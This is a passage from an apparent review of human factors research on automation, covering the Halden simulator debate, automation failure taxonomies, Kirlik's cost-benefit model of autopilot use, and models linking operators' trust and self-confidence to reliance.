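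Their own test used data collected in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. A computerised system helped them carry out operating procedures, and each crew used it at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual.

In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to isolate it by closing a separate block valve. The experimenters then introduced a disturbance, such as a leak, in which the stuck valve could cause a rapid loss of coolant. Finally the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the same fault again.

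Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect of degree of automation on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with degree of automation, the opposite of what the trade-off model predicts. They warned designers against extending the model from simple to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections of varying strength. One is that the fault was in a valve rather than in the procedure system. They thought a proper test would have made the procedure system unavailable or had it suggest wrong steps. A working aid may well help a crew manage a fault in the plant, so the finding that more automation did no harm is unsurprising. This is a good point about what the experiment tested, because the crews never had to detect bad advice from the aid.

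However, the procedure system could not continue past the stuck valve, so the crews had to take over the task. Two of the objectors had earlier counted circumstances outside the automation's design as automation failures. If the trade-off applies only to aids that break down or give bad advice, it leaves out many situations in which operators have to step in.

The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers scored how well the ratings agreed with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues also suspect that the ratings partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. That explanation of the rise is less convincing, because the same operators, with the same general knowledge, worked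 at all four degrees of automation.

In *A Response to Wickens et al. (2019)* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning countered that the 2014 meta-analysis had also accepted loose measures of awareness. For example, it treated following an aid's wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness. This is a serious weakness, because lost awareness was supposed to cause poor performance but was measured partly by poor performance.

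Wickens and colleagues also complained that the study gave too little weight to the operators' own opinions. As the degree of automation rose, operators reported more trouble cooperating with the automation and from being out of touch with the process. These were the clearest results in the experiment. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report that the degree of automation accounted for 41% of the variation within operators in ratings of cooperation and 20% in ratings of being out of touch. The same calculation gives about 11% for awareness, where the overall test was borderline (p = .05). The 30% that Jamieson and Skraaning report for awareness is for the upward trend alone.

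Licensed operators rated the more automated procedures as harder to work with, and these ratings deserved more attention than they got. They are not evidence of a trade-off in performance, though, because the operators handled the failure about equally well at every degree of automation. The operators may also have given these ratings because they were unfamiliar with the system.

Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, is another problem. With eight crews, a comparison between two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is larger than its standard deviation across crews, so a moderate decline in performance could easily go unnoticed. The pair's response added data from two more scenarios, which raised the power to 94%, and still found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This makes a large effect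 unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one, which could matter in a nuclear plant.

The remaining objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged. It therefore can't show that there is no trade-off, though it can count against the claim that failure performance worsens as the degree of automation increases. Oddly, when they compared this experiment with earlier ones in 2018, they entered a zero for it under routine performance.

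A smaller experiment in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF did measure both routine and failure performance. Jamieson and Skraaning report that automated procedures made routine performance more efficient and had no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. This is weak evidence of a benefit without a drawback, because the reported statistics imply only six participants, who worked alone and could ignore the procedure system if they wished. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe the participants inconsistently, as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

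Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also tested levels of automation in a complex control environment. Perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, in both normal and disrupted phases, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. These results are encouraging for automation, but the disruptions were to the work and were not failures of the automation.

### What counts as an automation failure

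Jamieson and Skraaning returned to this question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and that either mistake limits what models of human performance can explain. They proposed a taxonomy with three main categories, which can be applied to the aid for resolving aircraft conflicts:

- **Elementary failures** are breakdowns in the automation itself. The aid loses power, or a programming error makes it miss a conflict.
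- **Systemic failures** arise from the automation's connections to other things. The aid works as designed, but a faulty sensor gives it the wrong altitude.
- **Interaction breakdowns** come from a poor match between the automation and its users. The aid has changed to a mode that ignores some aircraft, and the display doesn't make this obvious.

They put human and organisational slips, such as switching the aid off by accident, in a separate category.

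Fifteen commentaries followed. Mumaw argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, including when the automation works as designed but an accident still happens. Another commentary applied the taxonomy to experiments on automated driving and found only two that used systemic failures.

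The distinction is a problem for any theory based on degree alone. A controller whose aid goes blank knows at once that something is wrong, while one whose aid has the wrong altitude may see a recommendation that looks normal. The degree of automation is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why one failure is harder to notice. However, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that they don't yet have evidence that the categories in their taxonomy affect performance differently.

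An experiment published in 2025 found that how well people cope with an automation failure depends greatly on which function fails. Its 192 participants worked on simulated air traffic with an aid that highlighted conflicts and near misses, an aid that resolved conflicts, or both, and the automation failed once. The share of participants who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with the highlighting aid than with the resolving aid. The trade-off model predicts the opposite, because the resolving aid has the higher degree of automation. The researchers suggest that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention.

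Participants who had both the highlighting and the resolving aid, and saw only the resolving aid fail, detected the failure 23.6 seconds faster than those who had the resolving aid alone. They also missed it less often, with a miss rate eight percentage points lower. Adding the highlighting almost certainly did not lower the degree of automation, yet it made the failure easier to detect. When both aids failed together, the miss rate was 15 percentage points higher than with the resolving aid alone. How much a failure harmed detection depended on whether it removed the cue that participants were using.

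Other laboratory results are mixed. In one experiment, participants worked at three degrees of automation under either routine or failure conditions. Degree and reliability each affected performance but did not interact. The trade-off requires an interaction, because a higher degree of automation is supposed to help under routine conditions and hurt under failure.

*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, and overestimated their own awareness. This fits the trade-off, but the study compares automation with no automation, so it can't show whether the harm grows with the degree of automation.

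### Why a ranking is not a mechanism

The trade-off is an inconsistent pattern that needs a mechanism to explain it, and researchers have suggested several. People may monitor automation less when it does more. They may remember a situation less well when they haven't chosen the action themselves, a version of the generation effect. Or they may lose the skills they need to take over.

All three would make performance worse after a failure, but they lead to different predictions. If choosing is what matters, controllers who must commit to a turn before seeing the computer's suggestion should cope better when the computer is wrong. If monitoring is what matters, a reliable alarm for faults in the aid should remove most of the harm. Loss of skill takes much longer than an experiment, so it can't explain why students do worse at a task they learned a few hours earlier. It could still be the main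 problem for a pilot who has used an autopilot for years.

A mechanism could also explain why the trade-off is sometimes absent. In the Halden experiment, the procedure system could not get past the stuck valve, which may have alerted the crews to a problem even if they had been monitoring poorly. If so, a system that continued despite the stuck valve might have produced the predicted harm at the same degree of automation.

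## Delegation as a weighing of costs and benefits

The trade-off model treats the degree of automation as the designer's choice. In many arrangements, the user can also switch an aid on and off, and an aid that stays off can do little good or harm. To predict performance, a designer therefore has to predict when people will use the aid.

One answer is a rule like Ana's, which counts the effort of setting up a machine against using it. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) borrows an example from Parasuraman and colleagues in which someone urgently needs copies of ten pages for five people. The photocopier can sort and staple them, or the person can do both by hand. The options differ in how long the job takes and in how long it takes to enter instructions on the touch panel. Someone who staples by hand may simply have noticed that doing so is quicker.

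### The autopilot that nobody used as planned

Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, applied this idea to an experiment that had not gone as expected. Participants flew a simulated scout helicopter over 100 square miles of partly forested country in 30-minute sessions. They earned points by collecting cargo and engaging enemy craft. They also commanded four friendly helicopters by typing strings of instructions into a text editor. In five of the crews, one person did both jobs and had to stop steering to type. The scout was stable, so when left unattended it coasted to a halt at the same altitude and stopped earning points.

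To use the scout's autopilot, the pilot placed a waypoint on a map with a cursor and pressed a button. The autopilot then steered around the trees to the waypoint, but it flew at no more than 75% of the manual top speed and burned more fuel. The experimenters expected the one-person crews to engage it before typing and to take back control afterwards.

None of the five crews did so. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, and one almost always flew by hand. The other two did a good deal of both, but were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times.

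The timings may explain this. Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and the typing it was meant to cover took 5 to 15 seconds. Setup could therefore take between a third as long as the typing and twice as long.

A simplified calculation, which is not Kirlik's own, shows why this matters. Let T be the typing time, E the time to engage the autopilot and D the time to disengage it, all in seconds. Suppose that delaying the typing costs nothing and that only distance counts. While the pilot types, the autopilot covers as much ground as 0.75T seconds of flying by hand. The scout makes no progress while the pilot is engaging or disengaging the autopilot, so switching it on pays only if

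0.75T > E + D

Disengaging took about one second, so with 7.5 seconds to engage, the right side is 8.5. With 10 seconds of typing, the left side is 7.5, and the pilot does better to let the scout stop. With 30 seconds of typing, the left side is 22.5, and the pilot does much better to engage the autopilot. The two sides are equal at just over 11 seconds of typing, which is within the range the crews faced.

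### Four states and two actions

The simplified rule leaves out the urgency of the typing and the time between sessions. Kirlik included both in a Markov decision process, a model in which a decision-maker moves between states and the best action depends only on the present state. The pilot is in one of four states, because the scout is under manual or automatic control and typing either is or isn't due. In each state the pilot selects manual or automatic control. The state must include the control mode because selecting the autopilot takes time only if it is off.

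Three of the model's six parameters describe the aid: the time to engage it, the time to disengage it, and M, the ratio of the pilot's performance to the autopilot's. The other three describe the task: the length of a typing session, the time between sessions, and P, the penalty for each second that the pilot delays typing. The autopilot earns one point per second, which sets the unit for M and P. Kirlik fixed the average typing session at 10 seconds, the average time between sessions at 40 seconds and the disengagement time at 1 second, and varied the engagement time, M and P.

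| State | If the pilot selects the autopilot | If the pilot selects manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, no typing due | Spends E seconds engaging it, earning nothing | Flies for 40 seconds, earning M per second |
| Autopilot, no typing due | Leaves it on for 40 seconds, earning 1 per second | Spends 1 second disengaging it, earning nothing |
| Manual, typing due | Spends E seconds engaging it, losing P per second | Types for 10 seconds, earning nothing |
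| Autopilot, typing due | Types for 10 seconds, earning 1 per second | Spends 1 second disengaging it, earning nothing |

A policy is a rule that fixes one action for each state. There are 16 possible policies, few enough to compare one by one, but Kirlik used a method that also works for larger problems. It starts with any policy, calculates its average earnings, changes the action in any state where another would earn more, and repeats until no change raises the average.

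Only four policies were ever best: always using the autopilot, always flying by hand, using the autopilot only for typing, as the designers intended, and flying by hand until the first typing session, then leaving the autopilot on. In the long run, the fourth policy earns the same as always using the autopilot.

The long-run earnings are easy to work out from the table. Constant autopilot earns 1 point per second. A pilot who always flies by hand earns M for 40 seconds out of every 50, an average of 0.8M. A pilot who follows the designers' plan goes through a cycle of 40 seconds of flying, E seconds of engaging, 10 seconds of typing and 1 second of disengaging, and so earns on average

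(40M + 10 − PE) / (51 + E)

Take a pilot who outperforms the autopilot by 40%, so that M is 1.4. Flying by hand all the time earns 1.12 per second. The designers' plan earns the following:

| Time to engage | No penalty for delay | Penalty of 2 per second | Penalty of 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| 8 seconds | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

Kirlik estimates that engaging the autopilot took eight seconds on average in the experiment. At that speed, the designers' plan is at best no better than ignoring the autopilot, and it is much worse when the typing is urgent. With a one-second interface, the plan is better in all three columns. The autopilot flies equally well in both rows, so making it faster to engage can also make it useful, and may be cheaper than improving how it flies.

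The model also explains how crews in the same cockpit could reasonably settle on opposite habits. When switching is too slow to be worthwhile, leaving the autopilot on earns 1 and flying by hand earns 0.8M, so the two are equal when M is 1.25. Pilots who are more than 25% better than the autopilot should always fly by hand, and the rest should leave the autopilot on, even if they fly somewhat better than it does.

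The full model is slightly more favourable to the autopilot than the simplified rule. In the simplified rule, each second spent engaging the autopilot is a second of flying lost, but in the full model the pilot would on average have spent a fifth of that time typing anyway. With 10 seconds of typing, 7.5 seconds to engage, and M set at 4/3 to reflect speed alone, the designers' plan therefore beats hand-flying after all, by 1.08 points per second to 1.07. A delay penalty of one-eighth of a point per second removes this lead, and so does counting fuel, which by Kirlik's estimate could bring M close to 2 for an excellent pilot.

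A more serious simplification is that the pilot in the model can't tell in advance whether a typing session will be long or short. Kirlik assumed that the time in each state follows an exponential distribution, in which short stays are common and the time already spent in a state doesn't help predict how much is left. With an average of 10 seconds, about 39% of typing sessions would be shorter than 5 seconds and 22% longer than 15, though the real ones lasted between 5 and 15 seconds. This mismatch doesn't affect the averages above, which depend only on the mean times. But a real pilot about to type a long string of commands probably knows that the session will be long. The best real strategy may have been to engage the autopilot only for long sessions, which none of the 16 policies can represent.

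### When the machine can be wrong

Kirlik's autopilot is slow to engage but never makes a mistake. Many machines are closer to the opposite. An automatic shutdown system, for example, takes no effort to use, but it may shut down the wrong thing or fail to shut down at all. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives designers a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should have such a job. The criterion uses the probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the machine miss failures and raise false alarms, and the costs of wrong responses and benefits of right ones.

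Let q be the probability of a failure, m a candidate's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. Let H be the benefit of catching a failure, C the cost of missing one, R the benefit of correctly doing nothing and A the cost of a false alarm. The candidate's expected value is then

q[(1 − m)H − mC] + (1 − q)[(1 − f)R − fA]

Subtracting the person's expected value from the machine's shows that the machine should have the job if

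q(m_person − m_machine)(H + C) > (1 − q)(f_machine − f_person)(R + A)

The left side is the gain from the machine's fewer missed failures, and the right side is the loss from its additional false alarms.

Suppose a pump is failing in 1 of every 1,000 checks. An operator misses 10% of failures and needlessly shuts the pump down in 0.5% of checks when it is healthy. A machine misses only 1% of failures but needlessly shuts the pump down in 2% of checks when it is healthy. Over 100,000 checks, the machine catches 9 more failures than the operator and causes about 1,500 more needless shutdowns. Delegating to the machine is therefore worthwhile only if a missed failure is at least about 167 times as bad as a needless shutdown. If the pump is older and is failing in 1 of every 100 checks, the machine catches 90 more failures for about the same number of extra shutdowns, and a ratio of about 17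 is enough. At a ratio of 100, the machine should check the older pump and the operator the newer one, even though their error rates are the same for both pumps.

This criterion improves on lists like Fitts's, which compare people and machines without accounting for how often the event occurs or how serious a mistake would be. But it is meant for designers, and it compares a person working alone with a machine working alone. A person deciding how to respond to a machine's alarm faces a different problem. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) works out this problem for a person who knows how often the machine is right. The person uses the machine's output to update the probability of a failure, then decides how much further evidence to require before acting.

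An alert can be so reliable that the operator's own judgment should not change the decision. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) considers an alert that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. The operator can start the cleaning or go and look inside. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. When the operator also thinks the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997. The expected cost is then almost 750 shekels for inspecting and less than a fifth of a shekel for cleaning. The operator should start cleaning even when suspecting that the alert is false.

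An operator who obeys every alert of this kind looks the same as one who has stopped thinking, and will occasionally throw away good milk. The calculation provides a standard for judging "misuse" and "disuse". By that standard, the milk operator isn't misusing the alert, and a helicopter pilot with an eight-second autopilot and urgent messages to type isn't disusing the autopilot. Some writers would call the pilot's behaviour rational disuse, but strictly it is disuse only to a designer who expected the pilot to use the autopilot.

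Checking a machine's work also takes time, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the difficulty and cost of validating the outcome among the task characteristics that bear on delegation. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and verify the result. The model then limits the worker's time or attention. If the limit is tight enough, workers can't do the task by hand, and those who are poor at spotting errors gain little by verifying. These workers delegate without checking, though they would have done the task by hand if they had more time.

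The paper describes this as a form of rational over-delegation. It is the opposite of what Kirlik's crews did, but the remedies are similar. If the model is right, an employer who finds staff passing on unchecked AI output could achieve more by extending the deadline than by warning them about AI's mistakes.

### Could have been rational, or was?

It is suspiciously easy to find, after the fact, a problem to which someone's behaviour was the optimal solution. Kirlik did not measure P precisely, and described it as perhaps best thought of as a ranking of how critical the typing was. The analysis also did not use a separate value of M for each crew. The model can therefore fit a crew that always flew by hand, since its M may have been above 1.25, as well as a crew that always used the autopilot, since its M may have been below 1.25.

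The two crews that used both modes are harder to fit, because they switched without regard to typing, which none of the four policies does. Kirlik suggests that they took manual control to close in on a target, since the map cursor was too coarse to place a waypoint right beside a piece of cargo. In the model, this means that M went up near targets. This explanation is plausible and agrees with what the experimenters informally saw, but if M may change whenever the behaviour changes, the model can fit almost any behaviour.

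Some choices also made little difference to the payoff. When the designers' plan earns 1.08 and flying by hand earns 1.07, no pilot could detect the difference in a 30-minute session full of trees and enemy craft. A crew that behaved optimally there may have done so by luck, from habit, or because they distrusted the autopilot and left it off.

Kirlik anticipated part of this objection and conceded that the model does not explain how people arrive at a strategy. It identifies what people would do once they had adapted well to the task. Skilled operators often adapt through long practice, without calculating anything. That is a fair defence of the method for airline pilots, but a weaker one for these participants, who were young men from a university and had not trained extensively on the simulator.

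Kirlik's much stronger reply is that, whatever the crews were thinking, an aid is hard to defend if it would not have helped them even if they had used it perfectly. This may be all that matters to a designer, who can use the calculation to reject an interface before anyone builds it, without taking a view on human rationality.

The best reply for a theory of delegation is that the model predicts how use will change. The journal version, *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* (Kirlik, 1993), presents it as a way to predict how a well-adapted operator will use a given aid. If the engagement time is cut from eight seconds to one, pilots with an M of 1.4 should start switching the autopilot on to type. If the typing sessions are longer, they should do so even with the slow interface. If the typing is more urgent, they should stop doing so with the slow interface. A pilot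 who acts from habit, like Carla, would ignore all of these changes, and a pilot who distrusts the autopilot's flying would have no obvious reason to respond to the length of the typing.

The right experiment would first measure each pilot's M in sessions without typing, then vary the interface and the task and compare the pilot's choices with the forecasts. It should use conditions in which the best policy outperforms the others by a wide margin, such as the one-second interface. Kirlik's 1991 report contains no such experiment, and its data come from a single interface.

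Other research suggests the forecasts will be partly wrong. *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* reviews experiments in which people's use of automation depended on how capable the automatic and manual modes were, as a cost-benefit account requires. It also cites studies in which people relied too much on automation, and others in which they relied too much on manual control. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) likewise starts from the difference in reliability between the aid and the person, and adds cognitive, social and motivational processes that can make the team do worse than it should. The optimal policy alone will therefore not predict what a particular person does, but it is still useful because measuring a bias requires knowing what unbiased behaviour would have been.

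### Drivers who look away for longer

Computational rationality tries to close the gap between optimal and actual behaviour by building human limits into the problem. A modeller specifies how blurred a person's vision is or how poorly they keep time, then finds the best behaviour possible within those limits. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) applied this method to drivers who use a touchscreen while the car helps them stay in the middle of the lane.

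Their model has three parts, each of which learns by trial and error in simulation. One part drives, and loses a point for every tenth of a second that the car is off the road. Another searches the screen for an item. A supervisor directs the eyes to one or the other. When the eyes are on the screen, the driving part has to estimate the car's position from memory. The estimate gets less certain over time, and the driving part has learned that uncertainty usually leads to lost points, so its expected reward falls. The supervisor receives only the expected rewards of the two parts, and it learns from them when to return the eyes to the road. With lane centring on, the expected reward from driving falls more slowly, so glances at the screen get longer, although nobody programmed this into the model.

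Jokinen and colleagues adjusted the noise in the model to fit a simulator experiment with eight conditions, which differed in speed, the number of items on the screen and whether the target was present. The model accounted for 89% of the variation in average glance length between conditions. They then compared the model, without further adjustment, with 27,676 sequences of touchscreen interactions recorded in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles on real roads. Glances got shorter as speed rose and longer with lane centring on, as the model predicted. The model accounted for 97% of the variation.

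The researchers fixed the parameters in one setting and made the forecast for another, which is the kind of test that Kirlik's model lacked. The 97% is less impressive than it sounds because it describes only six averages, for three bands of speed with lane centring on and off. The typical error was also 1.7, against 0.11 in the simulator. If both figures are in seconds, the model predicts the pattern of the glances far better than their length.

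The road data cannot isolate the effect of lane centring either. The cars that were steering themselves were also controlling their own speed. Drivers choose when to turn such systems on, probably favouring easy stretches of road, and the recordings have no information about the surroundings.

The forecast also concerns what drivers do once the automation is on. In the simulations, the researchers switched lane centring on or off and the model adapted to it. Jokinen and colleagues say their model leaves out some driving decisions, including whether to use such a system at all, which is the decision Kirlik's crews faced.

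## Trust and self-confidence as causes of reliance

Researchers most often use trust to explain whether people switch a machine on. In a cost-benefit model, the pilot's opinion of the machine's competence is a single number given as an input, such as p in Ana's rule. Models of trust are meant to explain where that number comes from and how it combines with people's opinion of their own ability.

Whether people use automation doesn't always show whether they trust it. A ship's officer may think the autopilot steers badly but leave it on because company rules require it. A driver may be sure that her car could handle the motorway by itself but steer by hand because she enjoys driving.

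Lee and See allow for such cases with a four-stage model taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. The officer intends to steer by hand, but the rules prevent it. The driver's trust is high, but her intention also depends on what she enjoys. Lee and See also describe operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to engage it.

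Perceived reliability, or how often a person thinks the machine is right, is one of the beliefs at the start of this chain. Some researchers merge it with trust. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1998 model that defines trust as the perceived probability that the system will be reliable in a given situation. This definition makes trust easier to put into an equation, but it leaves out what is at stake. Two ship's officers may agree that an autopilot is right 95% of the time, but the one in a narrow channel may be the only one unwilling to depend on it.

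Self-confidence is a person's trust in their own ability, and it can be high even when they also trust the machine. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that an estimate of the machine's reliability means little until a person compares it with something, usually their own reliability. They call the result of this comparison the perceived utility of the aid. On this account, improving a machine will not increase its use until people think it is more reliable than they are.

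People can misjudge both their own ability and the machine's. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to overrate themselves, as they do in many other settings. People may also overrate machines they have not yet used. Before a task with 200 trials, participants expected an automated aid to make 14 errors on average and a human helper to make 46.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray tested the comparison in the early 1990s with a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. Participants ran it for two hours a day over three days, and could switch each of its three subsystems between manual and automatic control at any time. One subsystem failed periodically. Each participant rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues,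 2023).

Trust fell when a fault occurred and when the plant's output efficiency dropped, and it also depended on its own earlier values. But trust alone did not predict who would use the automatic controllers. Use was strongly correlated with the difference between trust and self-confidence. Lee and Moray put this into an equation, which Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, set out in roughly this form:

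Use now = φ × previous use + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + A₂ × individual bias + noise

Use is the percentage of the trial spent under automatic control, and φ is the fraction of the previous trial's use that carries over. Suppose φ is 0.6, A₁ is 10 percentage points per rating point, and bias and noise are zero. An operator used automatic control for all of the last trial and now rates her trust in it two points below her self-confidence. She should use it for 60 − 20 = 40% of the next trial.

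Gao and Lee (2006) point out in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that operators seldom engaged the automation for only part of a trial. They tended to use it throughout when their trust was higher than their self-confidence and not at all when it was lower, so an S-shaped curve describes the relationship between trust, self-confidence and reliance better than a straight line.

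Dzindolet and colleagues also point out that once participants had assigned a subsystem to manual or automatic control, they were unlikely to change it in that session, even after a failure. Some people were prone to use manual control and others automatic. Part of the correlation could therefore come from stable differences between people. If confident operators always use manual control, their ratings will match their choices even if changes in trust never affect what they do. Lee and Moray's terms for previous use and individual bias allow for such habits but do not explain them.

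In an experiment by Dzindolet's group, people relied on their own judgment even when it cost them money. Participants saw 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a soldier was hidden there. After each judgment, they saw the answer from an automated aid called a "contrast detector". At the end, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides, and had to choose whether to be scored on their own answers or the aid's. Of those told that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

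The reasons participants wrote down go beyond trust. In one experiment, 23% said that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Among those with an automated aid, 17% thought it fairer to be paid for their own work, as did 44% of those with a human helper. People with this reason could trust the aid and still choose not to rely on it. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore include feelings of control and moral obligation in their framework, along with fatigue, boredom, the number of other tasks, and rewards and penalties.

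### Preference and a threshold for switching

Gao and Lee built their model on decision field theory, an evidence accumulation model that the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person considers one possible outcome after another, each outcome shifts their preference a little, and they choose when the preference passes a threshold. Gao and Lee illustrate it with invented payoffs. If a fault affects the automation, automatic control earns −500 and manual control earns 200. If a fault compromises manual control, automatic control earns 500 and manual control earns −200. For someone who gives a share w of their attention to faults in the automation, and takes the payoffs at face value, the advantage of automatic control is 700 − 1,400w. This is zero when attention is evenly divided. When 60% of attention goes to the automation's faults, it is −140, and the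 preference drifts towards manual control.

The original theory covers a single decision, but an operator in a control room decides repeatedly, and each choice affects what she sees before the next one. Gao and Lee's extension links these decisions in a four-step loop.

**Beliefs.** Let C be the machine's true capability and B the operator's belief about it. When she can see how the machine is performing, her belief moves part of the way towards the truth:

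B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

When she can't see it, her belief drifts back towards what she thought at the start:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀) × [B(0) − B(n−1)]

Here n is the time step. When b₁ is 1, the display conveys everything at once, and larger values represent a less clear interface. Her belief about her own capability follows the same two rules.

**Attitudes.** Trust T follows the belief about the machine, and self-confidence SC follows the belief about herself:

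T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B_machine(n) + noise

SC(n) = (1 − s) × SC(n−1) + s × B_self(n) + noise

A small s means that attitudes change slowly.

**Preference.** P(n) = T(n) − SC(n).

An operator switches from automation to manual control when P falls below −θ, and from manual control to automation when P rises above θ. Between the two thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

A worked example without noise shows how this produces inertia. It sets b₁ to 2, s to 0.5 and θ to 0.27, values Gao and Lee used. The machine's capability is 1 when it works and 0.2 during a fault. The operator correctly believes that her own capability is 0.6.

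| Steps since the fault began | Belief about the machine | Trust | Trust − self-confidence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.25 | Automatic |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.29 | −0.31 | Manual |

The machine is less capable than the operator from the start of the fault, and by step 3 she trusts it less than herself, but she doesn't take over until step 5. Her belief about the machine's capability lags behind its actual capability, her trust lags behind that belief, and the threshold delays her further. If b₁ is 10, the value Gao and Lee chose for a less informative interface, she takes 19 steps to take over.

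Suppose her trust has fallen to 0.2 and an engineer repairs the machine. If she can watch its performance while controlling the plant by hand, her belief recovers and she switches back to automatic control five steps after the repair. If she can judge the machine only by using it, she can't see the repair while in manual control, and her belief drifts slowly back towards its starting value. With b₀ at 50, again Gao and Lee's value, she returns to automatic control after about 90 steps, and she would return just as soon if the machine were still broken. If her initial belief in the machine had been 0.8 instead of 1, she would never return, because 0.8 − 0.6 is below the threshold.

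Relying on automation affects what people learn about it, because some automation reveals how well it works only when it is used. In Gao and Lee's examples, an air traffic controller can see how the radar is working without accepting its information, but someone at a photocopier has to use the automatic sorter to find out whether it works. They suggest that this difference could explain conflicting results in earlier research, where trust failed to recover fully after a pump's automatic controller improved, while participants in other studies returned to repaired automation without delay. The model uses a simple rule for beliefs, whereas in other accounts people learn from remembered episodes or by Bayesian updating.

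### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee compared the model with an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. Some participants heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise. Faults in automatic or manual control grew larger as the trials went on. They simulated 100 operators over 28 trials and compared how much of each trial the real and simulated operators spent in automatic control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions. In the condition where it did best, the simulated operators' average trust and self-confidence also correlated with six participants' ratings, at 0.90 and 0.86. In another condition, the correlation for self-confidence was only 0.47, largely because of one participant.

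These figures are encouraging, but they are not a test of prediction, because Gao and Lee chose the parameters partly by searching for values that fitted the same data. They also gave the model the size of each fault as the true capability, which a designer would not know for a new plant.

In their own checks on the condition with the 79% fit, setting the threshold to zero reduces the fit to 6%, because simulated operators then switch back and forth in mid-trial. Removing the smoothing of trust, by setting s to 1, reduces it only to 77%, and making the display perfectly transparent raises it to 80%. So the data strongly support some reluctance to switch, but barely support the idea that trust itself changes slowly. A habit of leaving the controls alone might fit the data nearly as well as the threshold.

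The prediction about hidden repairs has even less support. Every trial began in automatic control, so participants always saw some of the automation's performance, and Gao and Lee treated that performance as visible throughout. They showed the effect of hiding it only in simulation.

### Four combinations of trust and self-confidence

Williams and colleagues found that people who were high on both trust and self-confidence behaved differently from people who were low on both, which should not happen if only the difference between the two matters. They analysed data from 340 people, recruited online, who played a game in which they used a mouse to steer a penguin around six obstacles. Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant", which only amplified or weakened their mouse movements by a fixed factor. After each round, they rated their trust and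 self-confidence from 0 to 100.

Williams and colleagues fitted a partially observable Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of four hidden states, each combining high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. The probability of moving to another state depends on the current state, on whether collisions and game time went up or down, and on how strongly the assistant was set to scale the mouse input. Each state has its own probabilities that the player will use the assistant and will report high self-confidence, so Williams and colleagues can infer the likely states from the sequence of choices and ratings.

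| Hidden state | Probability of using the assistant | What the difference alone would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust, low self-confidence | 51% | Intermediate |
| Low trust, high self-confidence | 10% | Lowest |
| High trust, low self-confidence | 50% | Highest |
| High trust, high self-confidence | 89% | Intermediate |

Trust makes a large difference among confident players and none among unconfident ones. Subtraction cannot produce that pattern.

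The hidden-state model also predicted players' choices better than the difference between their reported trust and self-confidence did. Its area under the curve was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the difference and 0.5 for guessing. An area of 0.72 means that if one picks at random a round in which a player used the assistant and one in which a player didn't, there is a 72% chance that the model gives the first a higher probability of use. The comparison favored the hidden-state model, though, because Williams and colleagues fitted its 152 adjustable parameters to these players' choices before scoring it on the same players, while the difference had no parameters to fit.

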